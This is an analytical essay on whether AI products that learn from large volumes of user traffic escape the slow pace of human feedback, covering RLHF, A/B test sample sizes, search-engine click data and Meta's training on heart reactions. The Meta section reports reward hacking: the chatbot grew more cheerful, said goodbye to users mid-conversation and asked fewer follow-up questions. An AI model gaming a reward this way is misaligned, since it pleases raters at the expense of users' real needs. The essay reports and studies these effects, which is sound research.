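# Deployed AI Products as Parallel Interaction with Real People: Does Scale Remove the Human-Speed Limit on Learning?

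## The human-speed limit and the argument from deployed products

Developers train AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude largely on text people have already written and on practice tasks a computer can mark. These sources are not well suited to teaching skills such as persuading, advising, negotiating and managing, which depend on how other people respond, at their own pace. The *human-speed limit* is the claim that a machine can learn such skills no faster than people respond and change, however fast its hardware. One counterargument is based on AI products that have already been released. A released product talks with a great many people at once, and its developer can record what they wrote, how they rated the answers and whether they came back. These interactions and their records are the product's *deployment traffic*. If a model can learn from all of them together, the slowness of any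 one person may not matter much.

### Why people are slow to learn from

A model can practice computer programming quickly because a computer can test each program it writes and return the results in seconds. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), says this sort of practice requires an environment that is resettable, so that a new attempt can start from the same point, efficient, so that many attempts are possible, and rewardable, so that each attempt gets a score. Formal mathematics also meets these conditions. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) describes how AlphaProof, a theorem-proving program, began with about a hundred thousand human proofs and then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker.

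A salary negotiation can't be reset, because the other party remembers a clumsy first offer. A reply takes minutes or days, and an adviser may wait months to hear whether the advice helped. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, makes the same point about larger undertakings in his June 2026 essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. A thousand copies of a model can work on the same software task, each with its own identical copy of the files, but nobody can run a thousand copies of an election campaign or a court case. The result may take months or years, and nobody can then go back and change one move to see whether the outcome changes. Silver and Sutton, who are otherwise enthusiastic about machines that learn from experience, acknowledge that a new drug still needs real-world trials even when AI helps design it. They think such delays may naturally slow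 AI's self-improvement.

Still, AI systems have already acquired a good deal of persuasive skill through some mix of reading and training. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, reports on four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants, in which AI systems were more reliably persuasive than human experts on policy questions and charitable giving. It is unclear how much more these systems have to learn that only live people can teach, and how long that would take.

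### How a model learns from people's judgements

A language model's behaviour depends on its *weights*, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The standard way to adjust them in line with human opinion is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. People read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers then train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those picks. It gives every answer a score r, and in the usual formulation the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

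P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores mean that people are equally likely to pick either answer, and a two-point lead for A means about 88 people in 100 would pick it. The language model then produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

A reward model already eases the human-speed limit modestly. After people have chosen between answers once, it can score millions of new ones without them. But it learns only from those choices. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that a chosen answer is only better than the alternatives shown, and that all of them may be wrong. Raters also judge advice before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton call this "prejudgement" and think it limits performance, since the model cannot discover a strategy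 that its raters underrate. They would rather base rewards on results, such as a pupil's exam results for a language tutor, or whether the person who ate the cake found it tasty for a recipe.

A deployed product seems to offer this kind of feedback, because its users have a stake in the answer and some of them find out how things went. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* that future models must learn from natural conversations with users, whereas current models rely on feedback that experts prepared in advance. One of their two methods uses a user's follow-up message, such as a complaint, to revise the answer that prompted it.

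Talking to users does not by itself teach a model anything. As Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explained early in 2026, developers do RLHF in big chunks before release and then freeze the weights, so a user who praises an answer changes nothing in the model. For the model to learn from its conversations with users, the developer has to collect them, train on them and release the result. In one *round* of this process, the model acts, the results come in and the developer changes the model. The *cycle time* is how long a round takes, including safety checks and release. Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning* distinguishes such frequent releases from continual learning, in which a model would update its own weights after detecting how it had failed. The argument from deployed products requires only frequent releases.

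Rounds matter because some of a model's old data becomes less useful once the model changes. *On-policy data* comes from the same version of the model that the developer is now training. Suppose a negotiating assistant used to open with a high demand and now opens with a question. The archive has many replies to high demands, but very little on how people answer the question and even less on what to say after they answer. To learn that, the developer needs conversations with the new version, and people will have those at the usual speed.

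To find out whether a change helped, developers run an *A/B test*, assigning users at random to the old or new version and comparing the results. Without random assignment, keener users might be more likely to choose the new version, making it look better than it is. A/B tests partly answer Patel's complaint that nobody can replay the real world. The same person cannot have the same conversation twice, but a test with ten thousand people in each group can show which opening works better on average. This helps with tutoring sessions, which take place in thousands, but is little use for a presidential campaign, because there are not enough near-identical campaigns to randomise over.

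### Throughput and latency

Adding users to an AI product raises its *throughput*, the number of interactions it completes per unit of time across all users. It does not shorten *latency*, the time one interaction takes from the model's action to the person's response. If a million conversations are in progress and each user takes ten minutes to answer, the product receives a hundred thousand replies a minute. Doubling the users would double the replies, but each user would still take ten minutes. After the person responds, there is often a longer wait, the *outcome delay*, before anyone can tell whether the interaction did any good.

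Suppose researchers use the thousand classrooms to find a better way to teach fractions. If they have five candidate methods, they can try each one in two hundred classrooms and compare the results after a single year. But if each new method depends on what went wrong with the last, five revisions take five years, however many classrooms take part. Learning that needs R successive rounds, each with cycle time C, takes R × C, and the number of users does not appear in the formula. More users can still shorten the total indirectly, if each round yields enough extra information that the learner needs fewer rounds.

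Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* considers the extreme case, in which growth reaches infinity in a finite time. This can happen only if the time per round of improvement shrinks towards zero. If every round takes a month, a year contains twelve improvements, and twelve finite improvements have a finite total, however large each one is. This limit is quite weak, because twelve very large improvements could still transform a product within the year.

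### The argument in six premises

No single writer sets out the whole case for learning from deployed products, so the version below is reconstructed from pieces that Patel and others have published. It is split into claims, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

1. Deployment traffic is abundant. The product holds enough conversations to train on, and its developer may use them.
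2. People's reactions carry information about skill. This covers explicit feedback, such as a rating, and implicit feedback, such as rephrasing a question or leaving.
3. Optimising those reactions improves the skill itself, and does not merely make the answers more pleasing.
4. The situations that a learner needs to meet do occur in the traffic, including the rare and risky ones.
5. Learning needs few successive rounds, so most of the work can go on side by side.
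6. Outcomes arrive soon enough, so that the developer can connect them to what the model did and train on them while they still apply.

If all six hold for some skill, a developer can make up for the slowness of each interaction by running many at once, and the human-speed limit is no longer much of an obstacle. They may well hold for some skills but not others.

An assistant that advises people on how to ask for a raise could have many users. If a user replies that the suggested speech would enrage the boss, the developer can use that to improve the advice. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, because flattering advice is pleasant whether or not it works. Few users will try a bold opening just to help a company learn. The boss's decision may come three months later, in a conversation that the product never records. If good advice depends on several discoveries, each building on the last,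 the three-month wait repeats for each one.

More users would help with part of this, because they would bring more requests and a wider range of bosses. But they would not make flattery a more accurate signal or make the pay review happen sooner.

### Patel, Nadella and Reed

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2025), Patel objected that language models do not get better at a job with practice, as a human video editor does over six months. Once they can, the consequences might be enormous. Copies of one model would work throughout the economy and, unlike human workers, could merge what they learned, so a single AI would in effect be learning every job at once. Patel calls this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". The essay gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a person does.

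Six months later, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) described a possible mechanism, suggested by the researcher Beren Millidge. Specialised agents might go out to work and bring their lessons back to a central "hive mind" model, which would absorb them in batches. Patel suspects that each additional agent would add less than the last. In the June 2026 essay, Patel puts the share of an AI lab's computing power spent on running models for users at 30 to 50 per cent, and complains that this work does almost nothing to improve the model, even though only deployment reveals what users want and what mistakes the model makes.

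According to the same essay, a serious difficulty is that current methods learn very little from each example. Products that learn online, such as the coding tool Cursor, therefore have to train on one shared objective across a huge number of requests. The data an assistant could gather about a single firm is too little for that kind of training and too specific to include in a shared run. For now, pooling works best on what users have in common, which might be quite a lot for explaining things clearly but less for managing a particular team.

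Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to the original essay that machine and human learning differ in degree. AIs are worse than humans at judging whether they have done well and gain less from each update, but they are improving at both. Greenblatt also expects developers to compensate by training AIs on far more experience than any human gets and then deploying the result everywhere. This is the basic argument for throughput, and it does not depend on AIs learning as efficiently as people.

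Patel put the pooling idea to Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, in the November 2025 interview *Satya Nadella*. Nadella agreed that it would be "game set match" if a single model were the most widely deployed in the world, had access to all the data and learned continuously, but did not see the market going that way. Customers were using several models, much as they use several kinds of database, and Nadella doubted that any one model would win every field, country and type of customer. This forecast suits Microsoft's business, since the company rents out computing power for many developers' models, but it could still be right. If several developers share the market, each can pool only its own traffic. The human-speed limit would then allow each developer less throughput than a monopolist would have, but latency would be the same.

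Patel has wavered over how much the leader would gain. The December 2025 essay expected no runaway winner because rivals would soon copy a partial breakthrough. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, from August 2026, Patel expects the returns to being ahead to accelerate once deployment becomes part of training. Patel's example is Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company used internally from February and released in June. Had the model been learning from its users, it would have missed four months of experience during that gap. Patel also concedes that merging many users' separate updates into one model, which the "hive mind" depends on, may be harder than updating a model for each user.

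In *The Goodhart Singularity*, published in May 2026, Tom Reed disputes the expectation that AI systems doing AI research inside a datacentre will quickly become superhuman at everything else. Reed argues that models get good at what they can practise, and that for most work, written sources contain commentary on the task but no record of anyone doing it. Learning more from each example doesn't help when there are no relevant examples. Simulators can't supply them either, because the preferences of customers and voters are unknown until those people act. Reed therefore expects a sealed-off AI to get better at its own tests and at little else. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For Reed, the only way out is "arduous interaction with the real world in serial time". Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*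 reports a similar view of simulators from two reinforcement-learning researchers, who hold that the world is far more complex than any simulator.

Reed, who admits that some of this is guesswork, argues at length for the need for interaction but hardly at all for the need for "serial time". Data from outside the datacentre need not arrive slowly, since a million customers can reveal their preferences on the same afternoon. The closest Reed comes to a reason is an aside, credited to the writer Herbie Bradley, that the tasks people want done may shift in response to the AI already deployed. If so, a developer would have to wait for each release to change what people do before gathering the next round of data, and the rounds would have to happen in sequence.

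Reed says Patel holds a version of the same view, and they agree that deployment is necessary. Patel focuses more on how many copies can learn at once, and Reed on how long real-world feedback takes, though Patel's examples of campaigns and lawsuits show an awareness of the delay too. Much of their disagreement depends on how many successive rounds a skill requires. At one month per round, a skill that needs three rounds takes three months to learn, and one that needs three hundred takes twenty-five years, regardless of the number of users.

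## How much interaction there is, and what more of it adds

The argument from deployed products starts with a claim about quantity that is fairly easy to check. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users at the start of November 2026, up from a billion sixty days earlier. Adam Fry, who runs consumer products at OpenAI, gave these figures to the newsletter Big Technology, and IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026) reported them. In late February, ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026).

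OpenAI's latest published message count dates from mid-2025, when about 700 million weekly users were sending over 2.5 billion messages a day, or roughly 29,000 a second. These numbers come from a study by researchers at OpenAI, Harvard and Duke, cited in United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. The count had more than doubled in about eight months, according to TechRadar's *Google should be worried*. If each user still sends as many messages as in mid-2025, 1.2 billion users would send about 4.3 billion a day. The real number may be higher, because OpenAI finds that people send about 50 per cent more messages a day six months after signing up, according to TechWeb's *OpenAI：模型已覆盖全球超10亿活跃用户* (2026). The published 2.5 billion is the safer figure for calculations.

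Much of this traffic exercises the skills in question. Tutoring makes up about a tenth of messages, or 250 million a day. Relationships and personal reflection account for 1.9 per cent, or 47 million a day. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* classes about half of all messages as "Asking", where the user wants advice or information rather than a finished piece of work.

A developer can't train on everything its users type. Some users opt out, and companies that buy AI services often have contracts that forbid training on their data. Even if only one message in a hundred were available, that would still be 25 million a day.

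### An unusually large experiment on persuasion

Even the largest academic experiments on people talking to chatbots involve far less interaction than deployed products. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) paid 76,977 British adults to discuss political issues with language models instructed to change their minds. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group who had no such conversation. The three experiments ran from December 2024 to May 2025 and produced about 91,000 conversations, averaging seven turns and nine minutes each. Held one after another, the conversations would last about a year and a half. If each turn counts as one message from the participant, ChatGPT receives as many messages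 in 22 seconds.

Talking to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, shifted opinions 41 per cent more than reading a 200-word argument it had written. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the conversation's effect remained.

To make other models more persuasive, the researchers then trained a reward model on 56,283 of the conversations to predict how much a reply would change the person's mind. At each turn, a language model wrote at least twelve possible replies and the reward model picked the most promising. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, the average shift in opinion rose from about six percentage points to nine, which put it level with or ahead of one version of the much larger GPT-4o. In under fifteen seconds, ChatGPT receives as many messages as those 56,283 conversations contained, so volume would not stop OpenAI from doing the same.

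It is less clear how much the reward model had learned. It made the open models state more facts, or at least more checkable claims. Instructing a model to use facts and evidence raised its persuasiveness by 2.29 points, almost as much as the 2.32 points the open models gained from the reward model. A developer could have guessed that instruction without collecting any conversations, but someone had to test it on people to find out that it worked best. Hackenburg and colleagues compared it with seven other approaches. Some approaches supported by persuasion research, such as recasting an argument in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than a plain request to be persuasive.

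The method also did much less for models that their developers had already trained extensively, adding 0.63 points on average. The researchers suggest that these models' candidate replies were too similar for selection by the reward model to help much. Another method, training open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, did not significantly change how persuasive they were.

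Telling the model about the person it was talking to, including their starting opinion and sometimes their age and politics, made it less than half a point more persuasive on average. What persuades one person on a political question seems to persuade others too, at least in Britain, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to pool lessons from many users.

### How many replies it takes to detect an improvement

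Hackenburg and colleagues asked every participant for an opinion before and after. Most users of a product leave without giving any feedback, which greatly affects how much traffic a developer needs.

Suppose users give a positive reaction, such as a thumbs-up, to one reply in a thousand, a realistic rate for a button that most people ignore. The developer has a new version of the model and wants to know whether it raises this rate by 5 per cent, from 100 reactions per 100,000 replies to 105. The number of replies it needs from each version is roughly

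n = 16p(1 − p) / δ²

where p is the original rate, 0.001, and δ is the difference to detect, 0.00005. This gives about 6.4 million replies per version.

The 16 comes from two conventions. Statisticians commonly accept a 5 per cent chance of seeing a difference where there is none, and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. To meet both, δ has to be about 2.8 times the standard error, which is the typical random error in the difference between the two versions' measured rates. When each version produces n replies, the standard error is √(2p(1 − p)/n). Solving for n gives a multiplier of 2 × 2.8², or 15.7, which rounds to 16.

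Comparing two versions takes 12.8 million replies in total, about 0.5 per cent of one day's messages on ChatGPT. A laboratory collecting 2,000 replies a day would need about seventeen years to gather that many. OpenAI could in principle run nearly two hundred of these comparisons every day on separate slices of its traffic. It would have to interpret the results carefully, because even if none of the two hundred changes had any effect, about five would look like improvements by chance.

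The seventeen-year figure overstates the laboratory's disadvantage, because the laboratory can pay people to judge every reply. If they approve of half the replies, a 5 per cent improvement means going from 50 per cent approval to 52.5, and the same formula requires only 6,400 replies per version. The laboratory could collect those in a week. For this purpose, one judged reply is worth about a thousand ordinary ones, so ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily messages are worth about 2.5 million judged replies. That makes the advantage of scale much smaller than the raw message count suggests, but it is still over a thousand times what the laboratory collects.

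Scale also helps less with unusual skills. If a kind of negotiation comes up in one message in 100,000, ChatGPT gets 25,000 examples a day, and the thumbs-up test would take about seventeen months. A small company would have this problem even with common skills. With 100,000 users who each send 25 messages a week, it would need five weeks and all its users to run a single comparison. Premise 1 is therefore safe for common skills in the biggest products, but less safe elsewhere.

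### Counting people instead of messages

The formula counts each reply as independent evidence, but replies to the same person are not independent. A person who likes giving a thumbs-up will give it to mediocre answers as well as good ones, and five hundred replies to a person who never gives one add nothing to the comparison.

The usual correction multiplies the required number of replies by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

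where m is the number of replies each person receives during the test and ρ measures how alike one person's reactions are, on a scale from 0 to 1. In mid-2025 the average weekly user of ChatGPT sent about 25 messages a week. If ρ is 0.1, a week-long test needs 3.4 times as many replies as before, or about 43 million. If ρ is 1, so that each person either always reacts or never does, then 25 replies to one person are no more informative than one reply. The test then needs 12.8 million people. That is about 1 per cent of ChatGPT's present weekly users, so even this extreme case is well within OpenAI's means.

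It is therefore better to assign each person to one version for the whole test and to count people. This also keeps people from judging the old version more harshly after seeing a very good answer from the new one.

People are harder to count than messages. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* explains that the 2025 study counted logged-in users by their accounts and everyone else by cookies, which are files a website leaves in a browser. One person with two accounts, or with a phone and a laptop, could count twice. The actual number of people may therefore be lower than 1.2 billion, though nobody outside OpenAI knows by how much. In a comparison between two versions, the same person might also end up in both groups, which would make the versions look more alike than they are.

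There is also a limit to how short a test can be. If every ChatGPT conversation took part, 12.8 million replies would arrive in under eight minutes, but they would all come from people using ChatGPT in those minutes. A developer who wants to hear from both weekday office workers and weekend cooks has to keep the test open for at least a week, even with ten times as many users.

### Smaller errors and rarer situations

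Random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many people, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many. ChatGPT's growth from 700 million weekly users to 1.2 billion would reduce the random error in a measurement that includes everyone by only about a quarter. Once a comparison is accurate enough to identify the better version, further accuracy has little practical value. A larger sample also doesn't reduce systematic error. If people react well to flattery, collecting a billion of their reactions won't remove that bias.

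Extra volume is more useful for situations that are rare or new to the model. On ChatGPT, something that occurs once in a million messages happens about 2,500 times a day, and something that occurs once in a billion happens two or three times a day. If a model needs a thousand examples of each, the developer can collect the first set in about ten hours, but the second takes over a year. Doubling the traffic halves both times, a much larger improvement than it brings in accuracy.

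How long this continues depends on how many rare situations there are. Suppose the kth most common situation occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/k². The number of different situations the model has met after n messages then grows roughly with √n, and the share of new messages that involve something unfamiliar is proportional to 1/√n. A hundred times the traffic cuts that share to a tenth. If the frequencies fall much more slowly, in proportion to 1/k^1.1, a hundred times the traffic cuts the share by only about a third, and the model never gets close to having seen every situation.

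Both cases are *power laws*, meaning that multiplying the traffic by a given factor always cuts what remains by the same proportion. The diminishing returns that Patel expects from each additional agent may also follow a power law in the number of copies at work, according to a conjecture in the December 2025 essay. Patel doubts that the millionth AI consultant would see anything very important that the other 999,999 had missed.

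Patel gives no measurements to support this guess, though the arithmetic above shows at least one way it could come true. But knowing that returns follow a power law is not much help without the exponent, which sets how fast they fall. A hundredfold increase in traffic removes nine tenths of the unfamiliar messages in one example and one third in the other. Consulting could resemble either. It also matters whether the rare cases are the expensive ones, since an adviser who handles 99 ordinary redundancies well may still be taken to court for getting the hundredth badly wrong.

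Patel had another reason to doubt that extra deployment would give one company a decisive lead. Earlier feedback loops, such as learning from how people use chatbots or generating training data with existing models, had done little to reduce competition. The three leading developers were swapping first place every month or so, and Patel suspected that staff moving between companies, rumours or reverse engineering kept wiping out any advantage.

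This is decent evidence about competition but weaker evidence about learning. If three companies all improve quickly by studying their users, none of them may get ahead. They may also copy one another's discoveries, so that what one company learns from its traffic improves everyone's models. The human-speed limit concerns how fast the models improve, and a race can be close whether they improve quickly or slowly. Patel was also describing loops in which no model learned continuously from its users, so those loops may be a poor guide to what happens if one does.

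### What clicks did for search engines

Search engines have learned from deployment traffic for much longer than chatbots have, and economists have measured the value of that traffic to them. If people who type a certain phrase tend to skip the first link and click the third, the engine can move the third link up. Chatbots and search engines now overlap in use. According to IT之家, Fry said that ChatGPT handles about a fifth as many search-like queries as Google does.

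Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, used internal logs from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. They randomly picked 43,991 search terms with no recorded Bing searches in the previous year and followed them for the next year as searches accumulated. They measured quality by the *click-through rate*, the proportion of searches in which the user clicked the top result.

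Many common searches, such as "facebook.com", are easy to answer, so comparing common terms with rare ones would have exaggerated the value of data. The researchers instead looked at how results for the same term changed over time. But the people who search for a news event on its first day may differ from those who search a month later, so the researchers counted only changes in clicks that came from Bing showing different results or reordering them. They assumed that extra data can affect clicks in no other way.

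They found that quality rises with the logarithm of the number of searches. Going from 100 searches to 1,000 helps about as much as going from 10 to 100, but takes ten times as many additional searches. They predict that giving Bing all of Google's click data would raise its click-through rate from 23.5 to 24.8 per cent. They call this part of their work more speculative than the rest because it relies on strong assumptions.

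The predicted improvement is about 5 per cent in relative terms, the same size as in the thumbs-up example. OpenAI could detect a change that small with a fraction of a day's messages, but users might not care about it. In a separate experiment, Allcott and colleagues made Bing worse for some people by reversing the order of its ordinary results. These people noticed and gave Bing lower ratings, but their use of it did not fall by a statistically significant amount. The estimate was imprecise, and the data are consistent with a fall of up to nine percentage points.

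Data looks more valuable in a study of Cliqz, a much smaller, privacy-oriented search engine. In *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025) kept the engine's algorithm fixed and varied only how much data it received. Cliqz had been building its own index of the web since 2013, according to the paper's supplementary materials. More data about rare queries improved its results. Rare queries made up 74 per cent of the traffic in the study's data and explained the overall difference in quality between search engines. In their 2023 draft, Klein and colleagues add that with enough data, Cliqz's algorithm could produce results of similar quality to Google's, leaving aside results tailored to each user.

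The studies probably disagree less than they appear to. If quality rises with the logarithm of the data, the benefit of catching up with Google depends on how many times more data Google has. Bing has 11 per cent of the American desktop market that Allcott and colleagues studied, so Google has several times its data. The ratio must be far larger for an engine as small as Cliqz, and so is the expected gain. Rare queries matter for Bing too, since more than 38.7 per cent of its searches are for terms entered fewer than a hundred times a year. The gap between 38.7 and 74 is weak evidence of a real difference, because the studies use different search engines and samples.

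These findings support Patel's conjecture of diminishing returns, though the curve in the Bing data is logarithmic rather than a power law. The two can look very similar over a limited range.

Click data seems to explain little of Google's lasting lead in search. Google holds about 90 per cent of the world market, and in 2024 an American court ruled that it was a monopolist that had behaved anticompetitively. For a company to pull ahead through a feedback loop, more users must make the product better, and a better product must bring in more users. Allcott and colleagues estimate that both effects are small.

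Habit and unfamiliarity seem to matter more. When the researchers required Google users to choose a search engine, only 1.2 per cent switched to Bing. When they offered users $10 to use Bing for two weeks, 58 per cent accepted, and a third of those kept it when the payment ended. The researchers estimate that if people thought about their choice, could switch without effort and judged Bing's quality correctly, its share would rise from 11 to 24 per cent, but most people would still prefer Google.

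The value of the data matters in practice because the US Justice Department proposed making Google share data with rivals for ten years (Tech Brew, 2025). Allcott and colleagues expect data sharing to have little effect on market shares. Klein and colleagues think it is necessary for more competition but probably not enough.

Search is an imperfect guide to conversation. The Bing study measures how searches for a term improve the results for that same term, whereas a language model can apply what it learned in one conversation to a different one. If it learns from a thousand people how to explain compound interest, it may get better at explaining inflation without more data. That would make each conversation more valuable, but the model would also learn the common lessons sooner and gain less from the next million conversations. However, conversations branch, and after ten turns of advice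 about a divorce, the user and the model may be in a situation that no earlier conversation reached. There may therefore be more rare cases to learn than there are in search.

If chatbots follow a curve like Bing's, a developer with a tenth of ChatGPT's traffic would gain only modestly from having as much as ChatGPT. A developer with a few thousand users would be closer to Cliqz, with too few examples of most unusual situations to learn much from them.

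## What ratings, replies and return visits reveal

Premise 2 is that people's reactions carry information about skill. Search engines learn mainly from clicks, but most chatbots give users very little to click on, as *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) points out. Chatbot developers have to rely on other reactions, which differ in how often they occur, how soon they arrive and what they leave unclear.

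| Reaction | How common | When it arrives | What stays unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs or emoji | Well under 1% of replies | Usually within minutes | Whether the answer was right or merely pleasant |
| Choice between two answers | Only when the product shows two | Usually within minutes | Whether the better answer was any good |
| Next message | After every reply except a conversation's last | Usually within minutes | Whether it concerns the reply at all |
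| Work kept or deleted | Where users can accept or edit a draft | Minutes to weeks | Whether the user checked the work |
| Session length | Every session | When the session ends | Whether the user was absorbed or stuck |
| Return visit | Every user | Days or weeks | Which replies made the difference |

### Ratings, choices and messages

Few people rate answers. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant used by Google's programmers, who rated about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6 per cent. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1 per cent of messages on Meta's chatbot receive a heart, which is also the rate assumed in the previous section's calculations. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports 65 clicks on the dislike button in 40,000 sessions with a Chinese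 AI assistant.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyses ratings of Anthropic's Claude, warns that the users who give ratings are a self-selected group and that the conversations they rate may differ from ordinary ones. More traffic brings more ratings, but people who never rate conversations are still left out.

Side-by-side choices avoid some of these problems. On the website Chatbot Arena, users ask two anonymous models the same question and say which answer is better. Because both answers respond to the same question from the same person, an easy question or a generous mood can't explain the preference. But Arena users come to test models. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) note in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that Arena conversations are shorter than everyday ones and have more edge cases and badly defined tasks.

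A small experiment by Han and colleagues suggests that separate ratings are usable if a developer has enough of them. The team took a public set of paired answers, discarded one answer from each pair at random and trained a reward model on the rest. This model was only about 3 per cent less accurate at picking the preferred answer than one trained on complete pairs, and the gap shrank as the data grew. However, the data came from hired raters' choices.

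Users send follow-up messages far more often than they leave ratings. Nam and colleagues had a language model judge the sentiment of each programmer's next message. It detected sentiment in about 8 per cent of turns, thirteen times as many as had a rating. About seven in eight of these messages were negative. The model's labels matched those of human readers 75 per cent of the time. In the Chinese data, users nearly repeated a question about 159 times and rephrased one 73 times for every click on the dislike button. But a user may repeat a question either because the answer was bad or because they liked the poem they got and want another.

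When an assistant writes part of a document or a program, the developer can also see whether the user keeps it, and some coding tools already train on that information. Nam and colleagues consider acceptance a useful measure for automatic completion but not for conversation, where there is often nothing to accept. A user can follow advice about a pay negotiation without leaving a trace in the product.

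### Training signals and measures of whole versions

A rating, a choice or a complaint usually concerns one reply, so a developer can train the model to make similar replies more or less likely. Session length and return visits depend on many replies. The programmers in Google's logs averaged 97 messages each over the nine weeks. If one of them stops using the assistant, Google gets one negative signal about dozens of replies and can't tell from it which ones were bad.

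Return visits are still useful in A/B tests. If more people come back to version B than to version A, the developer has a reason to release B, but doesn't know what B did better or what to change next. Return visits are therefore better for checking a new version than for training it. Han and colleagues found that their methods for predicting hearts also worked for several other reactions, but they warn that very long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to model.

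Session length is also hard to interpret. In Google's logs, conversations with negative sentiment averaged about ten turns, compared with six for positive and four for neutral ones, so a developer who rewarded long sessions would partly be rewarding failure. Rewarding short sessions would be no better, because both satisfied and annoyed users often leave without comment. Hong and colleagues examined 2,000 complaints and found that over 83 per cent of the conversations ended immediately after the assistant's poor attempt to fix the problem.

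Developers can look for quick reactions that correlate with slower ones, such as return visits. At Google, a programmer's average sentiment in one four-week period correlated only weakly (0.15) with returning in the next. At Meta, a rise of ten percentage points in the share of messages a user gave a heart on the first day went with 8 per cent higher odds of being active in the second week. The same rise in thumbs-up went with 5 per cent higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7 per cent lower odds. A new user can reach a ten-point difference by leaving one heart in ten messages, though the average message has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of a heart. These are correlations, and people who already like chatbots may both leave more hearts and come back more often.

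### How Meta trained a chatbot on hearts

Han and colleagues at Meta wanted a reward from the chatbot's users instead of hired annotators. They chose the "Love" reaction, a heart that users can leave by pressing and holding a reply. Its meaning is fairly clear, it correlates with users returning to the product, and Meta has enough users to collect many hearts even though they are rare.

The researchers built a reward model from a million examples. Each contained a reply, up to ten turns of the preceding conversation and a label showing whether the reply had received a heart. A random million would have included only about a thousand hearts, so they added more examples with hearts until these made up 10 per cent of the total. At one heart per thousand messages, collecting 100,000 hearts takes about 100 million messages. ChatGPT receives that many in an hour, but a small company might need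 years. The reward model scored a reply with a heart higher than one without about 85 per cent of the time.

Next, they checked whether the reward model could predict what would happen in the live product. They took ten versions of the chatbot, none of them trained to attract hearts, and had the reward model score each version's answers to the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the rate of hearts in Meta's live tests. This is a strong result for anyone who wants to get round the human-speed limit, because a developer can reject an unpopular version without showing it to any users. But the prediction may become less reliable once a developer trains a chatbot to get high scores, since the chatbot may learn to give answers that the reward model overrates.

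The researchers then trained a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 this way. For each prompt, the model wrote four answers, and training made the highest-scoring one more likely. Separate reward models scored helpfulness, with a weight of 0.7, and safety, with a weight of 0.3. The researchers trained three versions of the chatbot, with weights on hearts of 0, 0.1 and 0.3. Each training run took a day or two on 256 processors.

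Finally, Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The rate rose from about 1,000 hearts per million replies to 1,097 in one case and 1,280 in the other. The smaller gain is only just statistically significant, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.7 to 18.7 per cent. That interval was calculated as if every prompt were independent, although the same person may have sent several. If each person sent three prompts and the similarity ρ between one person's reactions were 0.1, the gain would no longer be significant. The 28 per cent gain would remain significant after a far larger correction.

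The model had mainly learned to be more cheerful, giving more positive answers with more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The model also learned to say goodbye. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one in the training data. The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye to people who hadn't finished, then did it again on the next turn. This is *reward hacking*, in which a model raises the measured reward without achieving what the reward was supposed to measure.

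Both versions trained on hearts also produced about half as many follow-up questions as the original. For an adviser, this may be worse than a few stray goodbyes, because good advice often depends on first asking about the client's situation.

Han and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They found that the reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones and sometimes penalised proper refusals. They thought it was probably useful only for improving tone or style. They suggest counting hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, but leave that for future work. With enough users, a developer can learn from hearts, but mostly about how people like a chatbot to talk to them. That is part of managing or advising, but not the hardest part. OpenAI had trouble with a similar signal when it used thumbs ratings to train GPT-4o.

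### Turning a complaint into a lesson

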